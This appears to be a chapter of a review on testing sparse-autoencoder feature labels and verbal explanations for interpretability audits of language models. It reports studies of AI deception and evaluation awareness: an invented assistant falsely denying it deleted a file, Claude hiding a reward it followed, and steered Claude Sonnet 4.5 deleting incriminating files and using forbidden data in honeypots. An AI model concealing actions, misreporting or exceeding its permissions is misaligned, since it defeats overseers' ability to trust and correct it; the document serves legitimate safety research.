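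Detection scoring gives the scorer whole passages, some with the feature active and some without, and asks which ones the label fits. Let TP be the number of active passages that the scorer accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let FP be the number of inactive passages that it accepts and TN the number it rejects. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

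Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, the share of inactive passages that the scorer correctly rejects. It is useful when the numbers of active and inactive passages differ. EleutherAI tested each label on 50 active and 20 inactive passages, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71 per cent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent. The label "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision but misses every "won't".

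In fuzzing, a variant of detection, the scoring model sees passages with some tokens marked, sometimes the wrong ones, and has to identify the passages that are marked correctly. This tests whether a label identifies the right tokens as well as the right kind of passage. Both methods are much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection would cost $588 per 100,000 features, and simulation between $3,600 and $18,700. On 81 labels that people also rated, the cheaper methods agreed with the ratings about as well as simulation or better, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation.

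A low score may be caused by the feature rather than the label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that needs no label. A model is given four passages where the feature is active and one where it isn't, and has to pick out the one where it isn't. If it can't, the active passages may have nothing in common for a label to describe.

### A label that misses the distinction

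A label can score well on general text and still fail to distinguish the two conditions an analyst is comparing. Suppose the invented feature 20,417 is active only on false denials, where a speaker denies something the text has already shown them doing. The explainer receives 32-token passages, most too short to include the evidence, and labels the feature "denying responsibility", which also fits true denials. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to have this difficulty with any feature that depends on a long context.

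The scorer first applies the label to 100 general passages where the feature is active and 100 random ones where it isn't. This test is easy because few random passages contain a denial. The analyst then tests the label on 100 matched pairs of the kind described earlier. Both passages in a pair contain the same denial, but it follows a log that incriminates the assistant in one and a colleague in the other.

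| Label | Test | Active texts accepted | Inactive texts accepted | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "denying responsibility" | general text | 90 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "denying responsibility" | matched pairs | 95 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| "denying an action that an earlier record shows the speaker took" | matched pairs | 86 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
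| "denying an action that an earlier record shows the speaker took" | general text | 72 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

On the matched pairs, the first label does no better than guessing because it fits true and false denials equally well. To get the second label, the analyst adds near misses to the explainer's prompt. Near misses are texts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. In this case, they are ten true denials from the opposite condition, shown beside ten false ones with the logs included. "Denying responsibility" fits all twenty texts, so the explainer has to produce a label that fits only the ten active ones.

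The ten pairs in the prompt cannot also be the test, because in such a small set the conditions may differ by accident. If the colleague in all ten logs happened to be called Priya, the label "denials with no earlier mention of Priya" would separate the conditions perfectly but fail on other logs. The matched pairs in the table are therefore new, with different names, files and log formats.

The new label must also be retested on general text, in case it has become too narrow. Its recall there is only 0.72, but the cause may be the short passages rather than the label. A short passage may omit the earlier record, and without it the scorer can't tell whether a denial is false. Repeating the test with longer passages would show whether this explains the low recall.

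Published tests have made the inactive passages harder to tell from the active ones in other ways. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes using sentence embeddings to find inactive passages that are close in meaning to the active ones. EleutherAI experimented with passages that activate a different feature with a similar direction. Either method might find some true denials, but neither is designed to supply the particular contrast an analyst is studying.

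Automated agents can look for such contrasts themselves. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) tests and refines several candidate labels for each feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposed competing labels and wrote prompts to test them. Its labels for Gemma-2 features were better than those written in a single attempt.

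### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Researchers first used this method on neurons, the individual units of a network. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 and score the labels by simulation. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In an early form of the near-miss method, GPT-4 also generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on the neurons' responses to them, which raised the scores.

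In July 2024, EleutherAI released its open pipeline for SAE features and estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

EleutherAI later reported a balanced accuracy of 76 per cent for its labels, although accuracy could fall below 40 per cent on passages where a feature was only weakly active. It also tested whether labels could replace the SAE's encoder. Llama 3.1 8B read 32 tokens and the labels of various features, then judged which features were active on the last token. It found 42 per cent of the active features and correctly rejected about 90 per cent of the others. Only about 50 of the dictionary's 131,000 features are active at a time, so wrongly marking 10 per cent of the inactive ones as active would produce some 13,000 false positives. The model was even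 worse at predicting how strong an active feature was, with correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote and scored labels for 512 features of Qwen3.6-27B, with a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent, a recall of 71 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent. Half of the inactive passages were near misses, in which the feature's value was below the SAE's threshold, sometimes only just. Weak activations clearly remain a problem, as recall was only 37 per cent in the weakest of four bands of strength. This may be partly because Claude wrote each label from only the 16 passages that activated the feature most strongly. The rise from EleutherAI's 76 per cent to 81 per cent does not reliably measure progress, because the models,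 dictionaries and tests all differ.

### Labels from a direction alone

The corpus method needs a new pass over the text for every SAE, and its labels can only reflect what the corpus contains. A verbaliser avoids both limits because a feature's direction is a vector of the same size as an activation, so it can replace the activation in the prompt.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave feature directions to the NLA verbaliser for Gemma-3-27B without training it further. They ran these trials at Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and feature labels. Some of the descriptions matched the passages that most activated the feature, and some also resembled the label that Gemini had written from those passages. Lin and Chanin call the trials unscientific and do not know why the method sometimes works. The verbaliser had learned to describe whole activations, which combine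 many features, so a single direction is an unfamiliar input.

They also used the NLA to score existing labels. They used the reconstructor to turn a label into a vector and compared that vector with the feature's direction, but the two almost always matched very poorly. Comparing the label's text with the verbaliser's description worked better, particularly when they used only the description's last paragraph, which is about the final token.

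Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained Gemma models specifically for this task. The prompt is the same for every feature and ends with "The target concept is:". At a chosen layer, they add the feature's direction to the model's internal state $\mathbf{h}_s$ at each of the last four positions:

$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the average length of the four states, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Training adjusts only the layers after that point until the model produces the feature's Neuronpedia label.

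Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from one Gemma dictionary. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label, or 11.5 per cent of the full sample. The researchers therefore kept a feature only if a judge model found that its passages shared a consistent pattern and that its label was specific and fitted that pattern.

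The best version, trained on 48,000 features from layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B, agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52 per cent of new features that had passed the same filter, and for 56 per cent of features that had passed a stricter one. An untrained copy of the model agreed on less than 2 per cent of both sets. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and for later layers, at 27 per cent or less for layer 53. The trained verbaliser also worked on another dictionary for the same layer, agreeing with 64 and 66 per cent of the labels.

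These figures measure agreement between two labels by a lenient standard. The judge counted labels as agreeing if one was broader than the other or if they were strongly associated. "Denying responsibility" and "false denials" would therefore count as agreeing, although only one of them distinguishes the two conditions.

A verbaliser can also label features from a different model if there is a way to translate between the two models' activations. Meng and colleagues trained a matrix to convert directions from smaller Gemma models into the 27B model's coordinates. Compared with a verbaliser trained on the smaller model itself, the converted directions gave slightly better agreement for a 1B model (18.2 per cent against 17.6) and worse agreement for a 4B model (32.8 per cent against 37.6).

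An independent experimenter did something similar with NLAs, using 45 feature directions from Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenter fitted a linear map from Qwen's activations to Gemma-3-27B's on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, and used it to convert the directions for Gemma's verbaliser. The experimenter then compared Gemma's descriptions with those Qwen's verbaliser gave for the original directions. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, descriptions of the same feature scored an average of 0.16 higher than descriptions of different features. The margin rose to 0.21 when the experimenter mixed an average Gemma activation into each direction, which made the input more like the verbaliser's training inputs.

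The features covered very different subjects, such as war, music and cooking, so a description needed only the right general topic to do well. Such a description can still get the details wrong. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one feature was "food and recipes", but Gemma's verbaliser described the preparation of mushrooms. The experiment also didn't check any description against text where the feature was active, so two verbalisers could have given the same wrong description.

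*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used that check during training. Its verbaliser also started from Neuronpedia labels, but then proposed several candidate labels for each feature. Another model wrote texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score was the highest strength the feature reached on any of those texts. Preference training then taught the verbaliser to favour the highest-scoring candidate over a plausible one with a lower score.

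For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the verbaliser's labels scored 46 on a test of whether texts written from a label activate the feature. Labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from example text scored 40, and Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21. For one feature, the default label referred to web development and programming instructions, and a text written from it did not activate the feature at all. The verbaliser's label named the programming language Dart, and a text written from it activated the feature strongly. However, the training score depends on a single best text, so it does not directly penalise a label that covers only some of the feature's uses.

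### Where the two kinds of label differ

The two methods often agree on a feature's general subject but differ in how specific their labels are. In one example from Meng and colleagues, Neuronpedia labels a feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and their verbaliser labels it "forever". The feature was always most active on the word "forever", so the verbaliser's label was more accurate. In the mushroom example, though, the narrower label was probably worse.

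De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the two methods on the same features. With an NLA's description as the label, balanced accuracy was 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent obtained with another feature's label. The scorer accepted only 7 per cent of the passages in which the feature was active. Balanced accuracy was 67 per cent when Claude wrote the label from several NLA descriptions, given as example texts with the tokens that activated the feature marked.

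That extra step can carry the verbaliser's habits into the labels. For a feature that responds to "perpetuate", the NLA's descriptions contained the word but also frequent remarks that the text required a continuation. Claude labelled the feature as responding to word fragments and points where a sentence is expected to continue, and this label scored no better than chance. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also trained a model to write passages that activate a given direction. Anyone can check whether the passages do so by running the target model on them. Labels based on these passages reached 68 per cent. They were specific but too narrow, with a recall of 38 per cent, perhaps because the passages for each feature were too similar.

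This comparison may somewhat understate how well the NLA labels features. The test passages came from ordinary text, as did the examples used to produce the corpus labels. The verbaliser also received each feature's encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active. The decoder direction, which the SAE uses to rebuild activations, might have been easier for the verbaliser to describe.

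The same NLA did much better when a judge only had to choose among ten candidates. For each of 334 concepts, De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtracted the mean activation of texts without the concept from the mean of texts with it. Given the NLA's descriptions of these differences, the judge picked the right concept 93 per cent of the time. Another test used directions trained to steer a model towards 119 behaviours. The candidates included the opposite of each behaviour, and the judge was right 86 per cent of the time. An NLA's description can therefore often show which of two opposites a direction represents, even if it is a poor guide to exactly where a feature is active.

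A verbaliser's label for a feature may include a low-variance distinction that the same verbaliser leaves out when it describes a full activation. When the feature's direction is the only input, the verbaliser does not also have to describe everything else in the activation, so the description has more room for that distinction.

Isolating the direction doesn't help if the verbaliser never learned what that direction means. A verbaliser trained on corpus labels can also learn the labels' mistakes, as Meng and colleagues warn. If Neuronpedia's labels described both true and false denials as "denying responsibility", SAEVerbalizer would learn to do the same. An analyst could test for both problems by giving each verbaliser the direction of feature 20,417 and scoring the resulting labels on the fresh pairs of true and false denials.

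## Whether a label states what a feature means

Because a label such as "denying responsibility" is only a phrase, people may take it to describe the text that activates the feature, the difference between the two conditions that an analyst compared, the feature's effect on the model's output, or something the model believes. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a label score on general text tests only the claim about activating text.

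| Subject of the claim | "Denying responsibility", read this way | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | The feature is active where a speaker denies responsibility | Denials that leave the feature inactive, or other text that activates it |
| Difference between conditions | Replies in one condition deny responsibility and replies in the other do not | The feature still separates pairs in which both replies deny it |
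| Effect on the output | The feature makes the model deny responsibility | The model denies it just as often with the feature removed |
| Belief | The model takes itself not to be responsible | Its other behaviour relies on its having done the deed |

The invented feature 20,417 shows that a label can fit the text where a feature is active and still be wrong about what the feature means. The feature was active only on false denials. Its label did well on general text but failed on the matched pairs, where both conditions contained the same denial. If removing the feature left the denial in place, and amplifying it made the assistant quote the log entry that contradicts the denial, the label would also be wrong about the feature's effect on the output. Someone who read the label as the assistant's belief would conclude that the assistant thinks it never touched the spreadsheet, but a feature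 that responds to the conflict with the log suggests that the model represents the deletion. If a suspect's lie in a detective novel also activates the feature, the feature may have nothing to do with the assistant's view of itself.

### High scores from untrained networks

A label can predict activating text well even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings and others had random ones. As a control, they ran the trained models with a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, then scored the labels by fuzzing.

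In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, and only the control was close to chance. The gap was wider in the smaller models. Labels for a randomised network's features can be true, because the network still responds to a given word fairly consistently. An SAE can find a feature for that word, and a language model can name it. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the randomised models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer.

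A high average label score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has recovered anything the model learned. This gives little reason to doubt any particular feature of a trained model, which may be both highly abstract and well labelled. The average can be compared with the average for a randomised copy of the model, and the range of tokens that activate a feature helps show whether it is more than a word detector.

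### Similar text that leaves the feature inactive

Labels usually come from passages that activate a feature, and those passages do not show how often the feature is inactive on similar text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures this by giving GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asking for ten new ones of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The prompt leaves out the feature's label because adding it in early trials made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, which suggests that some labels were too general.

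Tian and colleagues tested features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of those tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages that imitated their real examples, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Poor imitations do not seem to explain this. Annotators who did not know where each passage came from rated 79 per cent of the passages that the features did not respond to as indistinguishable from real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83 per cent of the real examples mixed in.

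Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. Training favours few active features, so a general feature such as "mathematics" may be inactive on a passage about algebra if a more specific algebra feature is active there. The averages cover only fairly common features that remain active on short excerpts, a filter that removed about half of the sampled features in the smaller SAEs and 79 per cent in the larger ones. It would probably also have removed a feature for false denials, which depends on a long context.

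For an auditor, low sensitivity matters most when a feature is inactive. If the "denying responsibility" feature has a strength of zero on a reply, the reply may still contain a denial.

### Scoring a feature without a label

The odd-one-out test described earlier needs no label, so its result does not depend on the quality of one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* reports results for 56 features of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. The researchers took the test themselves, and 65 per cent of the time they correctly picked the one passage in five that did not activate the feature. Guessing would give 20 per cent. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than they did on most features, but its scores ranked the features in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.85. A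 method that takes less compute, which checks whether activating passages have similar sentence embeddings, correlated with the human scores at only 0.48. The embedding represents the whole passage and is not very sensitive to the token on which the feature is active.

In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak passage among four very strong ones 51 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance at finding a strong passage among weak ones. If each feature marked the presence of a single concept, weak and strong passages would look alike and Llama would have had to guess in both tasks. If the features measured how much of something was present, both tasks should have been equally easy. For some of these features, a label that fits the strongest passages therefore probably doesn't fit the weakest. The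 differences in the concealment study averaged a few hundredths of a unit, so weak activations may matter considerably in such comparisons.

### Cues, mixed features and circular names

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested automated labels for features of Llama 3.1 8B on their own short texts. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the token "coff". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was active on a photographer's exposure settings. Some labels fit their features well. A different coffee feature, from a middle layer, responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Ronge and colleagues tested only a few features, so their examples don't establish how often such errors occur.

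Such an error may barely lower a label's score, but it is serious when the two conditions differ in the use that the label leaves out. If one group of chats mentioned more funerals than the other, the "coff" feature would separate them, and a reader relying on its label might conclude that the groups differed in how much they discussed coffee.

Even a feature with one consistent use may only occur alongside the property of interest, as the "keys" feature did with GPT-2 small's failures. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a search through 32,768 features for ones that mark refusals and wrong answers. The search found a recognisable family of refusal features, for hedging, polite phrasing and the usual opening words. It found no comparable family for wrong answers, whose strongest features responded to topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted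 answer.

Calling the strongest of those a "wrong-answer feature" would name it after the search that found it. The feature's strength on wrong answers is not independent evidence for the name, because the search selected it for that strength. Chance alone can also produce a large difference. Suppose an analyst compares 50 concealing replies with 50 confessing ones, and none of 65,536 features is connected with concealment. If the features vary independently and their strengths are roughly normal, the largest difference between the two groups will typically have a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.9, which by convention is a large effect. The expected difference for the same feature on new replies is zero.

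*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) sorts prompts into categories such as contradictions and paradoxes, picks two features of Gemma 3 4B for each category, and plots their activity on the same small dataset used to pick them. One feature was active on 9 per cent of the paradoxes and no other prompts, and another was active on 25 per cent of the paradoxes and 6 to 8 per cent of the other prompts. The paper describes these features as correlational candidates and declines to call them "paradox neurons".

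New data rules out luck, but if it is collected in the same way, any cue that comes with the condition remains. For example, concealing replies sampled with the same system prompt would again omit the term "reward model". Giving the explainer passages from both conditions, without identifying which is which, helps keep the label independent of the search. If the explainer still produces the label "concealment", the label at least comes from the passages, although they may also share a cue.

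### Texas and California

Label scores show when a feature is active. To find out what it does, researchers have to change it and observe the output. In the standard example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", and they wanted to know whether it had identified the state as Texas before answering.

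The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder rather than an SAE. This is a network whose features, 30 million in this case, reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. The researchers used these features to build an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. They sorted the important features into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital", and settled the labels and groups before running any interventions.

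The graph led to specific predictions. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas identified the corresponding "California" features. Suppressing the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activating the "California" ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

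This result is hard to explain if the labels were badly wrong. The prompt still mentioned Dallas and asked for a capital, and the intervention changed only the features that supposedly represented the state. If the "California" features had merely promoted the word "California", the answer would have been "California". Šekrst and Geld use the case as their benchmark because the test was independent of the explanation and could have refuted it.

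The method has limits that apply to labels generally. Lindsey and colleagues manipulated groups of features, so the test provides little evidence about the label of any one feature. The features belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the model, although the answer "Sacramento" came from the model itself. The intervention guarantees some of the internal effects that the graph predicts, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the output. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

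A simpler intervention can confirm or correct a label. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama a sentence about a funeral in which five people lowered something. The unmodified model continued with "coffin". When they strongly suppressed the feature labelled "references to coffee", the model used "casket" instead. The feature's effect therefore matched the text that activated it, but the label fitted neither.

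### Label quality and steering

Labels are usually based on text that activates a feature, so a label that fits this text may still be a poor guide to what amplifying the feature does. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared label accuracy with steering performance across 90 SAEs for three open models. They scored each SAE's labels by how accurately a language model could use them to predict which texts activate the SAE's features. To score steering, they amplified features while the model responded to ordinary instructions. A judge gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the labelled concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so failing on any one gives a low score.

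They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. If $C$ pairs of SAEs have the same order on both scores, $D$ pairs have opposite orders and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Across the 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.30, so the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared or reversed among those with several hundred active features per token.

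Many features have little effect on the output, however good their labels are. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen-2.5-3B, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The correlation between an SAE's label score and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07.

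From this they conclude that label quality and usefulness for steering are nearly unrelated among the most effective features. The evidence is narrower, because the correlation compares whole SAEs and so does not show whether the better-labelled features within one SAE steer better or worse. It also uses the gain rather than the final score, and an SAE that starts from a very low score can easily show a large percentage gain. The figures do show that an analyst cannot choose an SAE by its label scores and expect its features to control the model.

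Steering can also produce the expected behaviour when a feature's label is wrong. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for the word "wait" may lengthen a model's reasoning by making it write "wait" more often, even if the feature represents only the word. In a small test on Gemma-3-12B, they amplified each of the three features that best separated mathematical reasoning from ordinary text. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. They do not take this as proof that the features are unrelated to reasoning, because strong amplification can disrupt a model in many ways. A change in behaviour supports a label only if the label predicted that particular change and other labels did not.

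The comparison also depends on steering strength and layer. Ronge and colleagues found that one coffee feature changed the subject of a response at a steering coefficient of 2, while features for other concepts needed 10 or 15. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers tended to have very little effect. If an analyst tries many settings and reports only the one that worked, the result is weaker evidence about the label than it seems.

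### Steering with an edited explanation

Verbal explanations allow a similar test, because the reconstructor can turn an edit into a direction. If $z$ is the original explanation, $z'$ the edited one and $h$ the activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compute

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the couplet about a carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation at the line break, and steered Claude Opus 4.6 at that token only. With enough strength the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

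This supports the claim that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. But the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the direction may just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem, using a system prompt with a line of code that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for a random odd number, Claude usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanations so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and averaged the resulting directions over five explanations of one token in the system prompt. Steering at that token with the averaged direction increased odd answers more than a random direction did, and every answer was still a number.

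The random direction is an important control because almost any disturbance might have weakened the reward's influence and restored the odd answers. The researchers report this control only for the reward experiment, whose result was also fragile. The share of even answers changed with the size of the reward in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public API.

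They take the result as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about its situation before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the steering direction encodes the edit itself and the model may treat it like an extra line in the prompt announcing a penalty for even numbers. On this reading, the experiment shows a causal link between the activation and the choice, but the activation might hold a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. Steering would have the same effect in all three cases.

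Adding a random direction cannot distinguish between these readings, because a random direction carries no content. One could instead add the direction being tested to a prompt that has no reward function and asks for any number. If odd numbers became more common there too, the direction would be acting at least partly as an instruction. If nothing changed, that would suggest that the direction alters something the original prompt put in place.

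Researchers would need evidence from more than one behaviour to support the word "belief". Suppose the office assistant has a feature labelled "knows that it deleted the file". If the label is accurate, removing the feature should not only change the denial but also make the assistant less likely to look in its own recycle bin and more likely to ask colleagues whether they moved the spreadsheet. If only the wording of the denial changes, the feature probably concerns the wording.

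### Labels as hypotheses

People who defend labels usually concede much of this. They treat a label as a quick guess that helps researchers decide where to look, and that researchers can test before relying on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the same approach to verbal explanations, and Ma and colleagues recommend it for features selected by a contrast. If an auditor picks out 20 features by their labels and 15 turn out to be irrelevant, the labels have still saved a great deal of work.

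This defence works better for features whose labels attract an auditor's attention than for those whose labels lead the auditor to skip them. An auditor who examines a feature with a promising label will soon discover if the label is wrong, but may never open a feature labelled "food and recipes" that separates the two conditions. It is therefore safer to select features by their measured difference and use labels only to decide which to examine first.

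Šekrst and Geld raise a deeper objection to treating explanations as hypotheses. Researchers can check a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour by steering or by inspecting training data. For hidden objectives and strategic deception, they usually know the right answer only when someone has planted it in a model organism, and a released model has no such answer to check against. Šekrst and Geld suggest setting the standard of proof by how serious a mistake would be. A known error rate may be enough for exploration, but an explanation should pass an intervention test before it enters an audit's findings. They would also record the words that identify an activation separately from the words that describe its role. An audit could treat labels in the same way, recording each claim in the table above separately and noting which ones have been tested.

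New matched pairs like those in the earlier example would test the claim about when a feature that separates false denials from true ones activates. Choosing between rival labels requires texts that only one of them fits. "False denial" and "contradiction of an earlier record" both fit feature 20,417, but only the second fits a message in which a user gets the date of a meeting wrong after the correct date has appeared earlier in the conversation. If that message activates the feature, "false denial" is too narrow.

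Ablation tests the claim about the output. The analyst subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and leaves everything else in place, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The prediction should be on record beforehand, for example that the assistant will admit the deletion more often when the log incriminates it and will behave as before when the log incriminates a colleague. Removing other active features of similar strength shows how much change to expect from the disturbance alone. If nothing happens, the label may be wrong about the output, or other features may carry the same information.

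The analyst checks the feature against a second SAE, trained on the same layer from a different random starting point, by running the same pairs through it and looking for a feature that separates them and points in nearly the same direction. A narrower SAE may be especially useful. Tian and colleagues found higher sensitivity at smaller widths, so its feature may respond to false denials that the original one misses. No published study appears to have measured how often labels that pass this check are correct. Agreement between SAEs also cannot rule out a shared cue, since two SAEs trained on GPT-2 small could both contain a feature for "keys", so the analyst still needs pairs that hold the cue constant.

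## Features and verbal explanations in audits of released models

Auditors of a model meant for release have no planted secret to check their findings against, but they can compare the model's output, its active features and the verbal explanations of its activations with one another. Anthropic first used interpretability tools in a pre-release assessment in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That assessment relied on features and steering. Anthropic added verbal explanations in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6.

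### Features for fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic ran both on the same texts, encoded their middle-layer activations with the same SAE, and ranked the features by how much their average strength rose between the snapshot and the final model. On tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. A feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose most on a set of honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave.

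Anthropic measured the features on the honeypot prompts alone, so the rise did not come from anything the model wrote about being tested. But the rankings also contained features for word fragments, punctuation in data files and sexual role play. Researchers chose four features to investigate because of their apparent meaning and replaced the automated labels with labels they wrote themselves, so the experiment did not test automated labelling.

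A separate comparison used only the output. Anthropic exaggerated the difference between the logits (next-token scores) of Sonnet 4.5 and those of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives Sonnet 4.5, and larger values magnify whatever changed between the two models. With $\alpha = 1$, the responses described the honeypots as tests more often and earlier. In one case, the amplified model said the scenario seemed designed to pressure it, while Sonnet 4.5 had taken the scenario at face value. This suggests that the scores reflected some recognition of the tests even where the text showed none.

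### Suppressing the features

Anthropic then steered against 14 directions, one at a time, to see whether they affected behaviour. Ten were features, including the four above and others with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

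| Test | Responses that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, every direction reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test, but only some led to misaligned actions. Suppressing ten random features with equal force produced no misaligned actions, so a strong disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

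In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has shared a company's techniques with students, and it learns that it could delete the files that show this during a maintenance window. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed a direction associated with being tested, the model deleted the files. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model did not produce the reasoning that usually accompanies such an action, so the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

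The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" also promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing rather than less aware of a test. Anthropic cannot rule out that its directions mix awareness with good behaviour, but considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the passages that activate the features seem to concern ethics. In one transcript with this feature suppressed, the model used private data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was "explicitly violating the data governance policy". This supports Anthropic's view, because the model still represented the rule well enough to state it.

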